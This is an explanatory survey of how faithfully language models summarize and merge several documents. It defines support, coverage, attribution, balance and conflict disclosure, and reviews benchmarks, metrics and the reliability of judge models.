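# Faithfulness of Language Models When They Merge, Summarize or Reconcile Several Documents

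## What it means to be faithful to several documents at once

Multi-document summarization means writing one shorter text from several documents on the same subject. People do it when they write literature reviews, news digests or the agreed minutes of a meeting from everyone's notes. Language models now do much of this work too. Search engines show overviews compiled from several web pages, and AI research assistants return long reports with citations. The documents a model is given to combine are its source set. The resulting text is faithful, roughly, if someone who reads only that text gets an accurate picture of what the source set contains.

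Researchers first studied faithfulness for single documents, where it mostly means that the summary contains nothing the document does not support. With several documents, sources can repeat a fact in different words, give the same detail with different precision, or contradict each other. They also come from different speakers, so a sentence can be accurate about one source and wrong about the rest. Guan (2026) argues in *Attributable by Construction* that models asked to write the summary in one step drop repeated facts without notice, hide disagreements, and credit a single document for what several support.

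Part of the difficulty is that many systems compare sentences by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. The embeddings of "30 killed" and "47 killed" are close, so Guan's system merges two claims only if each implies the other. Without that check, the precision of its merges fell from 90% to 71%.

### Three reports of a fire

An invented case shows what can go wrong. Report A, published on Monday, gives 30 dead in a fire at a depot and quotes the company that runs the depot, which blames a valve. Report B, published on Tuesday, gives the ministry's figure of 47 dead and adds that the cause is under investigation. Report C quotes a trade union, which says that workers had reported the valve twice. A model reads all three and writes:

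> Thirty people, most of them on the night shift, died in the depot fire (Report B). The reports agree that a faulty valve caused it.

This reads well but fails in five ways. We need two more terms to describe them exactly. A claim is a minimal statement that a reader can check on its own (some papers call it an atomic fact or an insight). One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must accept the second.

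| Property | Definition | Failure in the summary above |
|---|---|---|
| Support | The source set entails every claim in the output. A claim that it does not entail is a hallucination. | No report mentions the night shift. |
| Coverage | The share of the claims that ought to be in the output that are in it. A missing one is an omission. | The trade union's statement is missing. |
| Attribution | The output connects each claim to the source or sources that make it. | The figure of 30 comes from Report A, and the citation points to Report B. |
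| Balance | The output gives findings or opinions the weight they have across the source set. | "The reports agree" turns the company's opinion into a consensus. |
| Disclosure of conflict | Where sources contradict each other, the output says so and says which source holds what. | The figure of 47 has vanished. |

A version that keeps all five is nearly twice as long:

> The depot fire killed 30 people according to Report A (Monday) and 47 according to the ministry (Report B, Tuesday). The company blames a valve (Report A), which a trade union says workers had reported twice (Report C). The cause is under investigation (Report B).

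A summary can have one of these properties and lack another. "There was a fire at a depot" has perfect support and almost no coverage. Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so a summary can be rated faithful even when its coverage is poor. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), for instance, let a sentence count as faithful even if it omits some or all of the specific details in the source. Under those rules, "Thirty people died in the depot fire" is faithful to Report A, and the summary does not have to include the company's explanation.

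Even judging support alone requires deciding how much inference to allow. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs judges to accept only what the source directly supports or trivially entails, and to fail a sentence when in doubt. The looser 2025 rules allow reasonable implications. They also let a summary replace a broad term with a more specific one, even though "a vehicle burned" does not strictly entail "a lorry burned".

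*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives doubtful cases their own category. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document combined with general world knowledge, but not from the document alone. It is fabricated if it does not follow even from the two combined, but does not contradict the document either. In the paper's example, the source describes the golfer Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would see these as equivalent, but other readers would have to look it up. In single-document summaries, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations, and about 9% of sentences, averaged over the models tested, were Out-Dependent. Whether an evaluator counts Out-Dependent sentences as unfaithful can therefore affect a model's score as much as how often the model hallucinates.

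### Union, intersection, summary and synthesis

Coverage refers to the claims that ought to be in the output, which depend on the task. A union keeps every claim that any source contains, while an intersection keeps the claims the sources share. A summary selects what matters most for some reader or purpose. A synthesis combines the sources into an overall conclusion, which may not appear in any single source.

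Union and intersection have exact definitions. *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) gives them for two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$. Writing $\models$ for "entails" and $+$ for placing one sentence after the other, the union $u$ must satisfy

$$u \models s_1, \qquad u \models s_2, \qquad s_1 + s_2 \models u.$$

The first two conditions prevent omissions and the last prevents hallucinations. Pasting the two sentences together meets all three, so the task also needs a rule that $u$ repeats nothing.

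The intersection $i$ is the strongest statement that both sources support. Formally, $s_1 \models i$ and $s_2 \models i$, and $i$ entails every other statement $i^*$ that both sentences entail. For the death tolls in Reports A and B, if "30 dead" means at least 30, the intersection is "at least 30 people died". If it means exactly 30, the two reports share only something vaguer, such as that dozens died.

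To write a union, a model has to work out how each piece of information in one sentence relates to the other sentence. The 2023 paper distinguishes three relations and illustrates them with two news sentences about a US Army secretary who dismissed the commander of the Walter Reed hospital:

- Equivalent: "On March 1st" and "the previous Thursday" are the same date, given when the article appeared. The union states it once.
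- One more specific: "Francis Harvey" entails "Harvey". The union keeps only the full name, since the short form would lose information and both together would repeat it. (An intersection keeps the short form.)
- Disjoint: one sentence gives the reason for the dismissal, and the other adds that Harvey has since resigned. The union needs both.

This scheme does not work for sources that contradict each other, because a sentence that entails both "exactly 30 died" and "exactly 47 died" contradicts itself. The study's annotators could skip such pairs, for example two sentences in which the same shooting victim was a mother of 13 in one and a mother of 12 in the other.

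*One Reference or Many?* (2026) handles contradiction differently. It merges several peer reviews of a paper into one review to train models on. This "consolidation" includes every distinct piece of information, states shared points once and adds nothing, but where the reviews contradict each other, it keeps only the claim with the most support. That may be reasonable for making training data. The rule can't settle the depot fire example, because each figure has one source. If a fourth outlet copied Monday's figure, following the rule would mean keeping 30 and dropping the ministry's count.

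A better solution is to attach each claim to its source. "Report A gives 30" and "Report B gives 47" are compatible, so attributed claims can have a union even when the bare claims do not. Correct content then requires correct attribution, which is easy to get wrong. Attribution complicated 12 of the 50 sentence pairs that the 2023 study sampled. The study's guidelines also let annotators credit merged information to one reported source even if that source had supplied only part of it, which is an error by the definition of attribution above.

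No entailment formula can determine what a summary should contain, since two editors with different readers will select different facts. Synthesis raises a further problem when the sources disagree. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, study summaries of film reviews, where the question is what the critics thought overall and no single review holds the answer. Condensing the reviews works if the critics agree. If they disagree, any coherence in the summary comes from the summarizer, and the summary can "project a consensus that does not exist". For about 40% of the films in the study's data, critics took directly opposed views on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. The paper proposes computing the collective opinion with a formal model of aggregation before a language model puts it into words.

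### How well models merge and compare texts

The 2023 study is now mainly of historical interest, but its errors are instructive. Paid annotators took pairs of overlapping news sentences, picked one sentence in each pair as a base, highlighted what the other added, and worked the additions in. This produced 1,087 unions for training, 349 for development and 477 for testing. People were good at the task. In a check of 100 unions, the annotators had kept 98.3% of the content, measured in content words, and the sources supported 99.8% of what they wrote, although 8 of the 100 unions left something out.

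The models of the time did much worse. Crowdworkers scored three systems from 1 to 4 on each criterion:

| System | Coverage | Support | Avoiding repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA, fine-tuned | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

GPT-3 kept more information but repeated itself and added unsupported content, while T5 was conservative and left information out. PRIMERA, a model trained on groups of related documents, was the best overall, but only 29.7% of its unions were fully correct and another 26% had substantial errors.

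In the outputs of all three systems on 20 difficult pairs, 17 coverage errors arose because one phrase was more specific than its counterpart. Another 13 coverage errors and 13 support errors came from attaching information to the wrong person or event. In one case, the sources described a plane crash in which someone in the cockpit had turned off both engines, "something experienced pilots would not do". The merged sentence attached that remark to the plane's elevators, so its claim was unfaithful to the sources even though every word came from them. Outright invention was rarer, with three cases.

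Later work has moved to larger inputs. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) built a test set of 834 summary sentences that fuse an average of 2.7 statements each. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) had a language model merge whole documents with as little loss and repetition as possible. The share of merges that passed its quality threshold fell linearly as the number of documents rose.

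Another line of research covers summaries of only what several documents have in common. *Multi-Narrative Semantic Overlap Task* (2022) defined this task for alternative accounts of an event, and it is now called semantic overlap summarization. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Semantic Overlap Summarization Task*, Salvador, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning news articles and on pairs of company privacy policies. A plain one-sentence instruction scored better than more detailed prompts in 61.7% of the combinations of model, metric and dataset. Although the task is formally defined as a set intersection, the annotators of the news pairs began with different ideas of what "common information" meant, and some wrote few or no words. The dataset's builders kept only pairs for which at least two of the three annotators had written 15 words or more.

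*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested 14 open models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, on pairs of full accounts of the same event or topic. The models had to extract every pair of clauses that overlap, every pair that conflict, and everything that appears in only one account. Gemma-4-31B did best, with an F1 score above 75% for the unique material, 61% for overlap and 49% for conflict. F1 combines the share of a model's extractions that are correct with the share of the correct items that it finds.

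Hossain and Karmaker then made the task easier in steps to see which part was difficult. Gemma scored 87% when given a single pair of clauses and asked whether they conflicted, 75% when given the relevant clauses from both texts and left to match them up, and 49% when it also had to find the clauses in the full texts. The smaller Qwen-3-8B scored 75%, 47% and 19% on the same tasks. So a model that would spot the conflict between 30 and 47 when shown only the two sentences may well miss it when given the full articles. Fine-tuning on the task raised Qwen-3-8B's score on conflict to 51%, slightly above that of the Gemma model, which is four times its size and had not been fine-tuned.

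These numbers should be read with caution because the test included no closed model from a leading laboratory and used reference answers produced by language models. Human checkers agreed with 83% to 96% of those answers, with the lowest agreement on conflict. One of the paper's examples of a conflict pairs an official claim that a policy would reduce household costs with an admission that it could raise costs for some households. Both statements can be true, so some of the low score on conflict may reflect uncertainty over what counts as a conflict.

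### Faithfulness and truth

All five properties compare the output with its sources, not with the world. If the ministry has miscounted, a faithful summary repeats the miscount. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) make the same separation in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. To test whether a source passage *P* supports a statement *s*, the evaluator asks whether an ordinary listener would agree that "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately avoid judging whether *s* is a fact, and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Their definition also ties each statement to a time, which matters for the depot fire because Monday's count of 30 may have been correct on Monday.

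A true statement can also be unfaithful to its sources. One of the errors in the sentence-union study is a merged sentence about the actor Peter Capaldi, whom the BBC had announced as the new lead in *Doctor Who*. The model added that the announcement came during a live broadcast. This was true, and the detail evidently came from the model's training data, but it was a hallucination because neither source sentence mentioned it.

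Some tasks, such as data fusion, do aim at truth. A data fusion system receives conflicting values for the same item from several databases or websites and has to return the correct value, or the correct set if there can be several. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts tailored to the subject area beat four classic methods on three benchmark datasets, and that language models stayed ahead in an experiment designed to limit their use of background knowledge. Such a system might well return 47 for the depot fire, and 47 is probably the better number. But as an account of the three reports, "47 people died" still fails on disclosure, because a reader cannot tell that the sources differed. A model that has learned to find the right answer won't necessarily mention the wrong ones, so someone who also wants to see those has to ask for them.

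### How the documents reach the model

The simplest method is to put the whole source set into one prompt. The model can then compare any passage with any other, but the order of the documents can influence the result when it should not. Salvador and colleagues state this requirement explicitly for the overlap between two documents, which should be the same whichever document comes first. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favor, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the overviews favored whichever article came first.

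A second method divides the work into stages. Guan's system extracts claims from each document, groups the equivalent ones and flags conflicts, selects which groups to use, writes the text, and checks each sentence against its sources. A person can inspect what passes between the stages, but the writing step receives only the claims selected for it. The final check can catch a claim that was extracted incorrectly, but not one that was never extracted.

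The third method gives the job to agents, models that choose their own next steps and use tools such as a search engine. For example, a deep research system uses one or more agents to search the web and write a long report with citations. The agents' searches determine the source set, so it isn't fixed in advance. If no agent opens Report C, the final text will lack the trade union's warning about the valve, even if every claim is supported and correctly cited and the text covers everything the agents read.

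## How faithfulness is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

A careful reader can check a summary of three short news reports in a few minutes. Checking a summary of fifty long documents can take days, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Split the output into claims. "The company blames a valve, which a trade union says workers had reported twice" contains two.
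2. For each claim, find the source passages most likely to support it, usually by comparing embeddings.
3. Test whether those passages entail the claim. Some systems use a small classifier trained on pairs of texts with the labels "entails", "contradicts" and "neither". Others use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output.
4. Average the results over all the claims.

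Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, write the last three steps as a formula, with sentences in place of claims. For each summary sentence $s_j$, they find the $K$ most similar source sentences and add the $w$ sentences on either side of each. This gives $K$ snippets $d_{j,1}, \ldots, d_{j,K}$. A metric $M$ scores the sentence against every snippet, and the best score counts:

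$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k} M(s_j, d_{j,k}).$$

The score of the whole summary is the average over its sentences.

Older scores such as ROUGE do not test for entailment. ROUGE counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one written by a person. If the reference is "The depot fire killed 47 people", the sentence "The depot fire killed 30 people" shares five of its six words and scores well, although the number is wrong. The accurate paraphrase "The blaze at the depot claimed forty-seven lives" shares only two words and scores badly. ROUGE also does not compare the summary with the sources, so it cannot measure whether the sources support it.

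### What counts as one claim

The score depends on how the first step divides the text. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim or three (the medal, the event and the year). If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 as one claim and 2/3 as three. *Molecular Facts* reports that different splitting methods average from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore, a well-known score of this type, changes with the splitting method. Because the splitter can introduce errors, the paper recommends discarding any claim that the original text does not support.

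Claims also need enough context to make sense alone. Nobody can check "He has since resigned" without knowing who "he" is, but a splitter that fills in the name may fill in the wrong one. When *TriQua* (2026) compared three splitting methods, the method whose claims most often made sense alone also produced more claims that the original text did not entail.

Splitting a summary into claims does not always make the check more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination detectors (classifiers and judge models) on four datasets with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked lists of claims and 77.4% when it read whole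 summaries with its best prompt. Several of the small classifiers did better with claims.

Entailment classifiers can also miss unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared three entailment scores with human ratings of 51 summaries of clinical trials. The best score had a correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness, and the match was worst for unsupported claims. A sentence about how a drug works could get a high entailment score because nothing in the trial record contradicted it, even though the record did not mention the mechanism.

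### Recall, false discovery and citations

If someone has listed the claims that ought to be in the output, two simple fractions measure coverage and excess:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expected claims that the output contains}}{\text{expected claims}}, \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{\text{produced claims that match no expected claim}}{\text{produced claims}}.$$

With 4 expected claims and 5 produced ones, of which 3 match, recall is 3/4 and the false discovery rate is 2/5.

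Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, compute both for each summary and average them over all summaries. They call the false discovery rate the "hallucination rate", but it covers more than hallucinations. If the user asked only about casualties, an accurate sentence about the valve would count as a false discovery. They also read more than 700 of the produced claims and found that most errors were claims that ignored the instructions (for example by straying from the topic) or were too generic.

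Deciding what counts as a match is also hard. Belem and colleagues have a judge model compare each expected claim with each produced claim in both directions, label each comparison "no", "partial" or "full", and keep the lower label. The scores then depend on whether "partial" counts as a match. If one of the three matches above is partial and does not count, recall falls to 2/4 and the false discovery rate rises to 3/5. Belem and colleagues counted partial matches as correct, a choice that changed the results in their data by less than 5% for news articles but by about 30% for conversations.

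Citations have their own pair of measures, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined with an entailment classifier. Write $\phi(p, s) = 1$ if passage $p$ entails statement $s$, and 0 otherwise. A statement $s$ with the set of citations $C$ has a citation recall of 1 if $C$ is not empty and

$$\phi(\text{all passages in } C \text{ joined together},\ s) = 1.$$

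A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the statement does not need it:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{the passages in } C \text{ without } c,\ s) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Averaging over statements gives citation recall, and averaging over citations gives citation precision. Here is how this works for four statements about the depot fire:

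| Statement | Cites | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's report put the death toll at 30. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| A trade union says workers had reported the valve twice. | A, C | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| The company blames a valve that workers, according to a union, had reported twice. | A, C | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The ministry puts the death toll at 47. | C | 0 | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4 and citation precision is 4/6. Report B gives the ministry's toll, so the source set supports the last statement, which fails only on attribution.

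The rule gives no partial credit. If the statement about the company and the union cited only Report A, that citation would score 0, even though Report A supports half of the statement. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) also objects that the rule may penalize extra citations too heavily. For example, a reader might welcome a link to Report A beside the union's statement, as background on the valve. The automatic scores of Gao and colleagues matched human labels 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

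High citation scores are also easy to get by copying. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers left out much of what the questions called for.

### Scoring against several documents

An accurate summary of several documents can score poorly for faithfulness when it is checked against each document separately. Suppose a summary has five sentences, and each accurately reports a different one of five documents. Each document supports only one of the five sentences, so the summary scores 20% against each document and 20% on average.

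Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, use this example to explain why scores for individual documents mix up support with coverage. Their solution is to score each sentence against the document that supports it best, and only then to average over the $m$ sentences:

$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{i} M(d_i, s_j).$$

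The example now scores 100%. Taking the minimum instead would require every document to support every sentence, which only an intersection could satisfy.

Wan and colleagues tested these rules on 1,020 summaries with human labels from eight datasets. They used GPT-4o as a judge and MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to check claims against documents. The table shows balanced accuracy:

| Rule for combining documents | MiniCheck | GPT-4o |
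|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| Average | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Maximum | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| All documents in one prompt | not tested | 64.1% |

Taking the maximum was the best way to combine separate scores, though even 64% is not far above guessing. Under this method, a sentence that correctly combines the company's explanation with the union's complaint fails, because neither report entails all of it. "Thirty people died" passes even though the reports disagree on the death toll, so a high score does not show that the summary disclosed the conflict.

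A judge that reads all the documents in one prompt can combine information from them, but document order affects its verdicts too. Wan and colleagues rearranged the documents so that those most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. On a set of news articles whose original order was random, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy shifted by up to 7.8 points. They recommend scoring the summary against each document separately and taking the highest score, which avoids this problem with little loss of accuracy.

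Wan and colleagues then used the maximum rule to study the models that write summaries. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, mostly summarized sets of five documents or five sections of a scientific paper. They matched each summary sentence to the document that supported it best and compared the scores by that document's position. On four of six datasets, sentences matched to middle documents had weaker support than those matched to the first or last. On sets of 100 documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus also did worse in the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better there.

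GPT-4o's support score also depended on the order of the documents. With 100 documents, it was 62.7% when the most important ones came first and 84.6% when they came last. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or the end helped at those positions, but telling it to focus on the middle often did not. Summarizing the documents separately and merging the results gave lower support than the plain prompt on every dataset in that test.

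These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. The position results also rely mainly on MiniCheck, which had a balanced accuracy of 63%.

### How reliable the detectors are

A good metric's score should depend on a summary's meaning, not its wording. To test this, Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should leave them just as faithful, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation ("the valve failed" becomes "the valve did not work"). The sources were science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. None of the six metrics they tested gave stable scores throughout. MiniCheck's scores moved very little overall but dropped on negations in the legal summaries. UniEval's dropped on negations in all three datasets. AlignScore's fell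 sharply on paraphrases, negations and shortened versions of the legal summaries.

The same study shows that the absolute scores mean little. A score of 0.6, for example, does not mean that 60% of the claims have support. The original summaries of computer science papers averaged 0.72 with UniEval, 0.15 with AlignScore and 0.03 with BARTScore. AlignScore's average for the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when the snippets grew from one sentence to five.

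In the legal and fiction datasets, scores tended to be lower for general claims that overlapped with many parts of the source. In the sets of papers, many metrics tended to score such claims higher, perhaps because several papers repeated the same claim. If so, these metrics may underrate claims that only one source makes.

No human checked that the rewritten summaries kept their meaning, so some of the drops in score may have been correct. The test also measures only stability, not accuracy, so a metric that gave every summary 0.5 would pass it perfectly.

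Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, compared hallucination detectors with human annotators on difficult cases. They had ten language models summarize the same passages, ran five detectors on the summaries, and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled the 660 summaries in the final set. Against these labels, the twelve detectors tested had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%.

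That does not mean the detectors guess at random on ordinary summaries, because the selection removed the easy cases and some of the detectors compared were used in the selection. Tamber and colleagues later got 68.8% on FaithBench with OpenAI's o3-mini, after excluding summaries with ambiguous labels. Most of the passages were under 400 words, so FaithBench doesn't test how well detectors work on a large source set.

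Results on ordinary summaries are better but still mixed. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, whose benchmark is called MSumBench, compared four judge models with human annotators. The models' support scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.55 to 0.67 in English and 0.41 to 0.59 in Chinese.

### Errors in the human labels

All these comparisons assume the human labels are right. In FaithBench, agreement between annotators who worked alone was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for the clear cases, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was counted as a separate category. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

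Labels for whole summaries can also be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But most benchmarks collect a single label per summary, and an annotator who reads two good sentences and one bad one may still call the summary faithful. *Averaging Bias* tests for this indirectly. Five judge models labeled every sentence 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), and the researchers combined these labels by taking either the minimum, which is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, or the mean.

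If the annotators follow the strict rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum always equals the human label. The mean matches it less well. For summaries of $M$ sentences, each of which has support with probability $p$, the correlation $\rho$ between the mean and the strict label satisfies

$$\rho^2 = \frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \cdots + p^{M-1}}.$$

For three sentences and $p = 0.8$, $\rho$ is about 0.89. So if the mean matches the human labels at least as well as the minimum does, and the judge's error rate is low enough, the annotators did not follow the strict rule.

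The mean did better for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on two others. Problems with the first two benchmarks weaken those results. One of them, HaluEval, labels the original reference summaries "faithful" and counterparts with hallucinations "unfaithful", so its labels show little about how annotators weigh sentences. In the other, more than half of a sample of sentences were fragments or too unclear to label.

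The paper's manual check is stronger evidence. Depending on the benchmark, between 2% and 40% of the summaries labeled "faithful" contained a sentence that all five judges had flagged. An annotator rechecked 78 of these sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unfaithful.

People overlook errors within sentences too. In MSumBench, annotators accepted a sentence saying a resolution had passed with unanimous support, when the source said only that "the ayes have it". The judges were less reliable at this level. Of 20 sentences that people had accepted but all five judges had faulted, 9 contained a real error. Still, a detector that catches small errors will lose points on a benchmark whose annotators missed them.

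Showing annotators a model's verdict can make their labels less accurate. For MSumBench, experts rechecked an earlier dataset whose annotators had seen such verdicts, and 95% of the wrong labels matched the model's verdict. In MSumBench's own annotation, one copy of Llama 3.1 argued that a sentence was faithful, a second argued that it was not, and a third reviewed both arguments before the annotator decided. The resulting labels had a balanced accuracy of 93% against the experts' labels, compared with 80% for the earlier dataset.

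### When the judge shares the writer's weaknesses

A model that confuses "30 dead" with "at least 30 dead" when it writes will probably make the same mistake when it checks. On MSumBench, skill at summarizing and skill at judging summaries had a correlation of 0.71, so a model that summarizes poorly is likely to check its own work poorly too. Models can also overrate their own summaries, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, or underrate them, as Llama 3.1 70B did. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges preferred their own summaries more strongly when those summaries shared fewer phrases with human-written ones.

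Using a different model as the judge keeps it from favoring its own work, but different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct.

A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much information as

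$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\bar\rho$, which is 2.6 in the first study and 4.8 in the second. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

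Even a different type of evaluator may not be independent of language-model judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two "decision models", which are built differently from those judges, and found that they tended to be wrong on the same cases as the judges. The paper could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters. Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. When the five judges in *Averaging Bias* unanimously contradicted the annotators about a summary, the recheck mostly found that the judges were right.

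Human annotations can improve a judge's accuracy more than adding judges does. Tamber and colleagues gave a judge other summaries of the same passage, along with human annotators' notes on the errors in those summaries. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. A majority vote of four models with the same notes, including o3-mini, reached only 80.2%. People must first annotate several summaries of each passage, so the method suits a fixed benchmark better than a new set of documents.

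People can also measure a judge's errors and correct for them. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), people and the judge both label a small calibration set. This gives the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad outputs that it rejects. If the true share of supported claims is $\theta$, the judge will pass a share

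$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims ($q_1 = 0.95$) and rejects 60% of unsupported ones ($q_0 = 0.60$). A writer with 80% of its claims supported scores 84%, and a writer with 60% supported scores 73%. If the second writer shares the judge's weaknesses, and the judge therefore rejects only 40% of its unsupported claims, its score rises to 81%, just three points below the first writer's. For this reason, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of judge and writer separately, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models by default.

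Audits need to include claims that the judge passed, because these include any errors it missed through shared weaknesses. The auditor should check each claim against the sources without seeing the judge's verdict. If 100 claims chosen at random from those the judge passed contain no errors, the error rate among all passed claims is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. This kind of audit cannot find omissions, because it samples only claims that appear in the output.

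## Added and missing content

Omissions are harder to find than hallucinations because they leave no claim in the summary to check against the sources. A checker needs a list of the claims the summary should contain, and compiling one for real documents is slow. One alternative is to choose the claims first and have a language model write documents that contain them.

### A test with known answers

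Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, built ten source sets this way, five of news articles and five of conversations. For each set, a language model listed subtopics of a topic, such as managing stress for a conversation among three students preparing for an exam. The model then wrote specific claims for every subtopic, such as a student recommending a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. It then wrote about 100 documents of roughly 750 words, each based on a random selection of the claims. Every claim appears in at least five documents, and the researchers know which ones.

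The model receives the whole "haystack", which averages 93,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a question about one subtopic. It has to answer in bullet points and cite the documents that support each one. The prompt specifies the number of bullets, which equals the number of planted claims on that subtopic, so a model cannot raise its score by writing a longer list. The test has 92 questions, with an average of 6.75 planted claims each.

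The coverage score of a planted claim is 100 if a bullet states it fully, 50 if a bullet states part of it, and 0 otherwise. The citation score compares the documents that the bullet cites with the documents that really contain the claim, and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. The joint score multiplies the two for each claim and averages over all $n$ planted claims:

$$\text{joint} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{coverage}_i \times \text{citation}_i,$$

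with the citation score written as a fraction, and as 0 for a missing claim. Here is the paper's own example:

| Planted claim | Coverage | Correct citations | Documents found | Citation F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a 5-minute break after every 25 minutes | 100 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 29 | 29 |
| Use the app Calm for 15 minutes each morning | 50 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 73 | 36 |
| Do 10 minutes of deep breathing before bed | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
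| Score of the summary | 50 | | | 51 | 22 |

The bullet about Calm left out the 15 minutes each morning, so it got half marks. The citation score is also stricter than the measures of Gao and colleagues, which give full marks for citing a single document that supports the claim. Under this score, a model that cites one of the five documents containing a claim has a recall of 20%.

Laban and colleagues tested models with the full haystack of documents and with a selection of about 15,000 tokens from the most relevant documents. Two people wrote ten summaries from the same kind of selection, spending up to two hours on each.

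| Writer | Coverage, full haystack | Citation, full haystack | Joint, full haystack | Coverage, selection | Citation, selection | Joint, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| People | – | – | – | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

Models already matched people on coverage in 2024. Claude 3 Opus covered slightly more from the full haystack than people did from the selection. The joint scores were low mostly because of citations. GPT-4o scored all the summaries, and its coverage scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores, compared with 0.77 between two human annotators.

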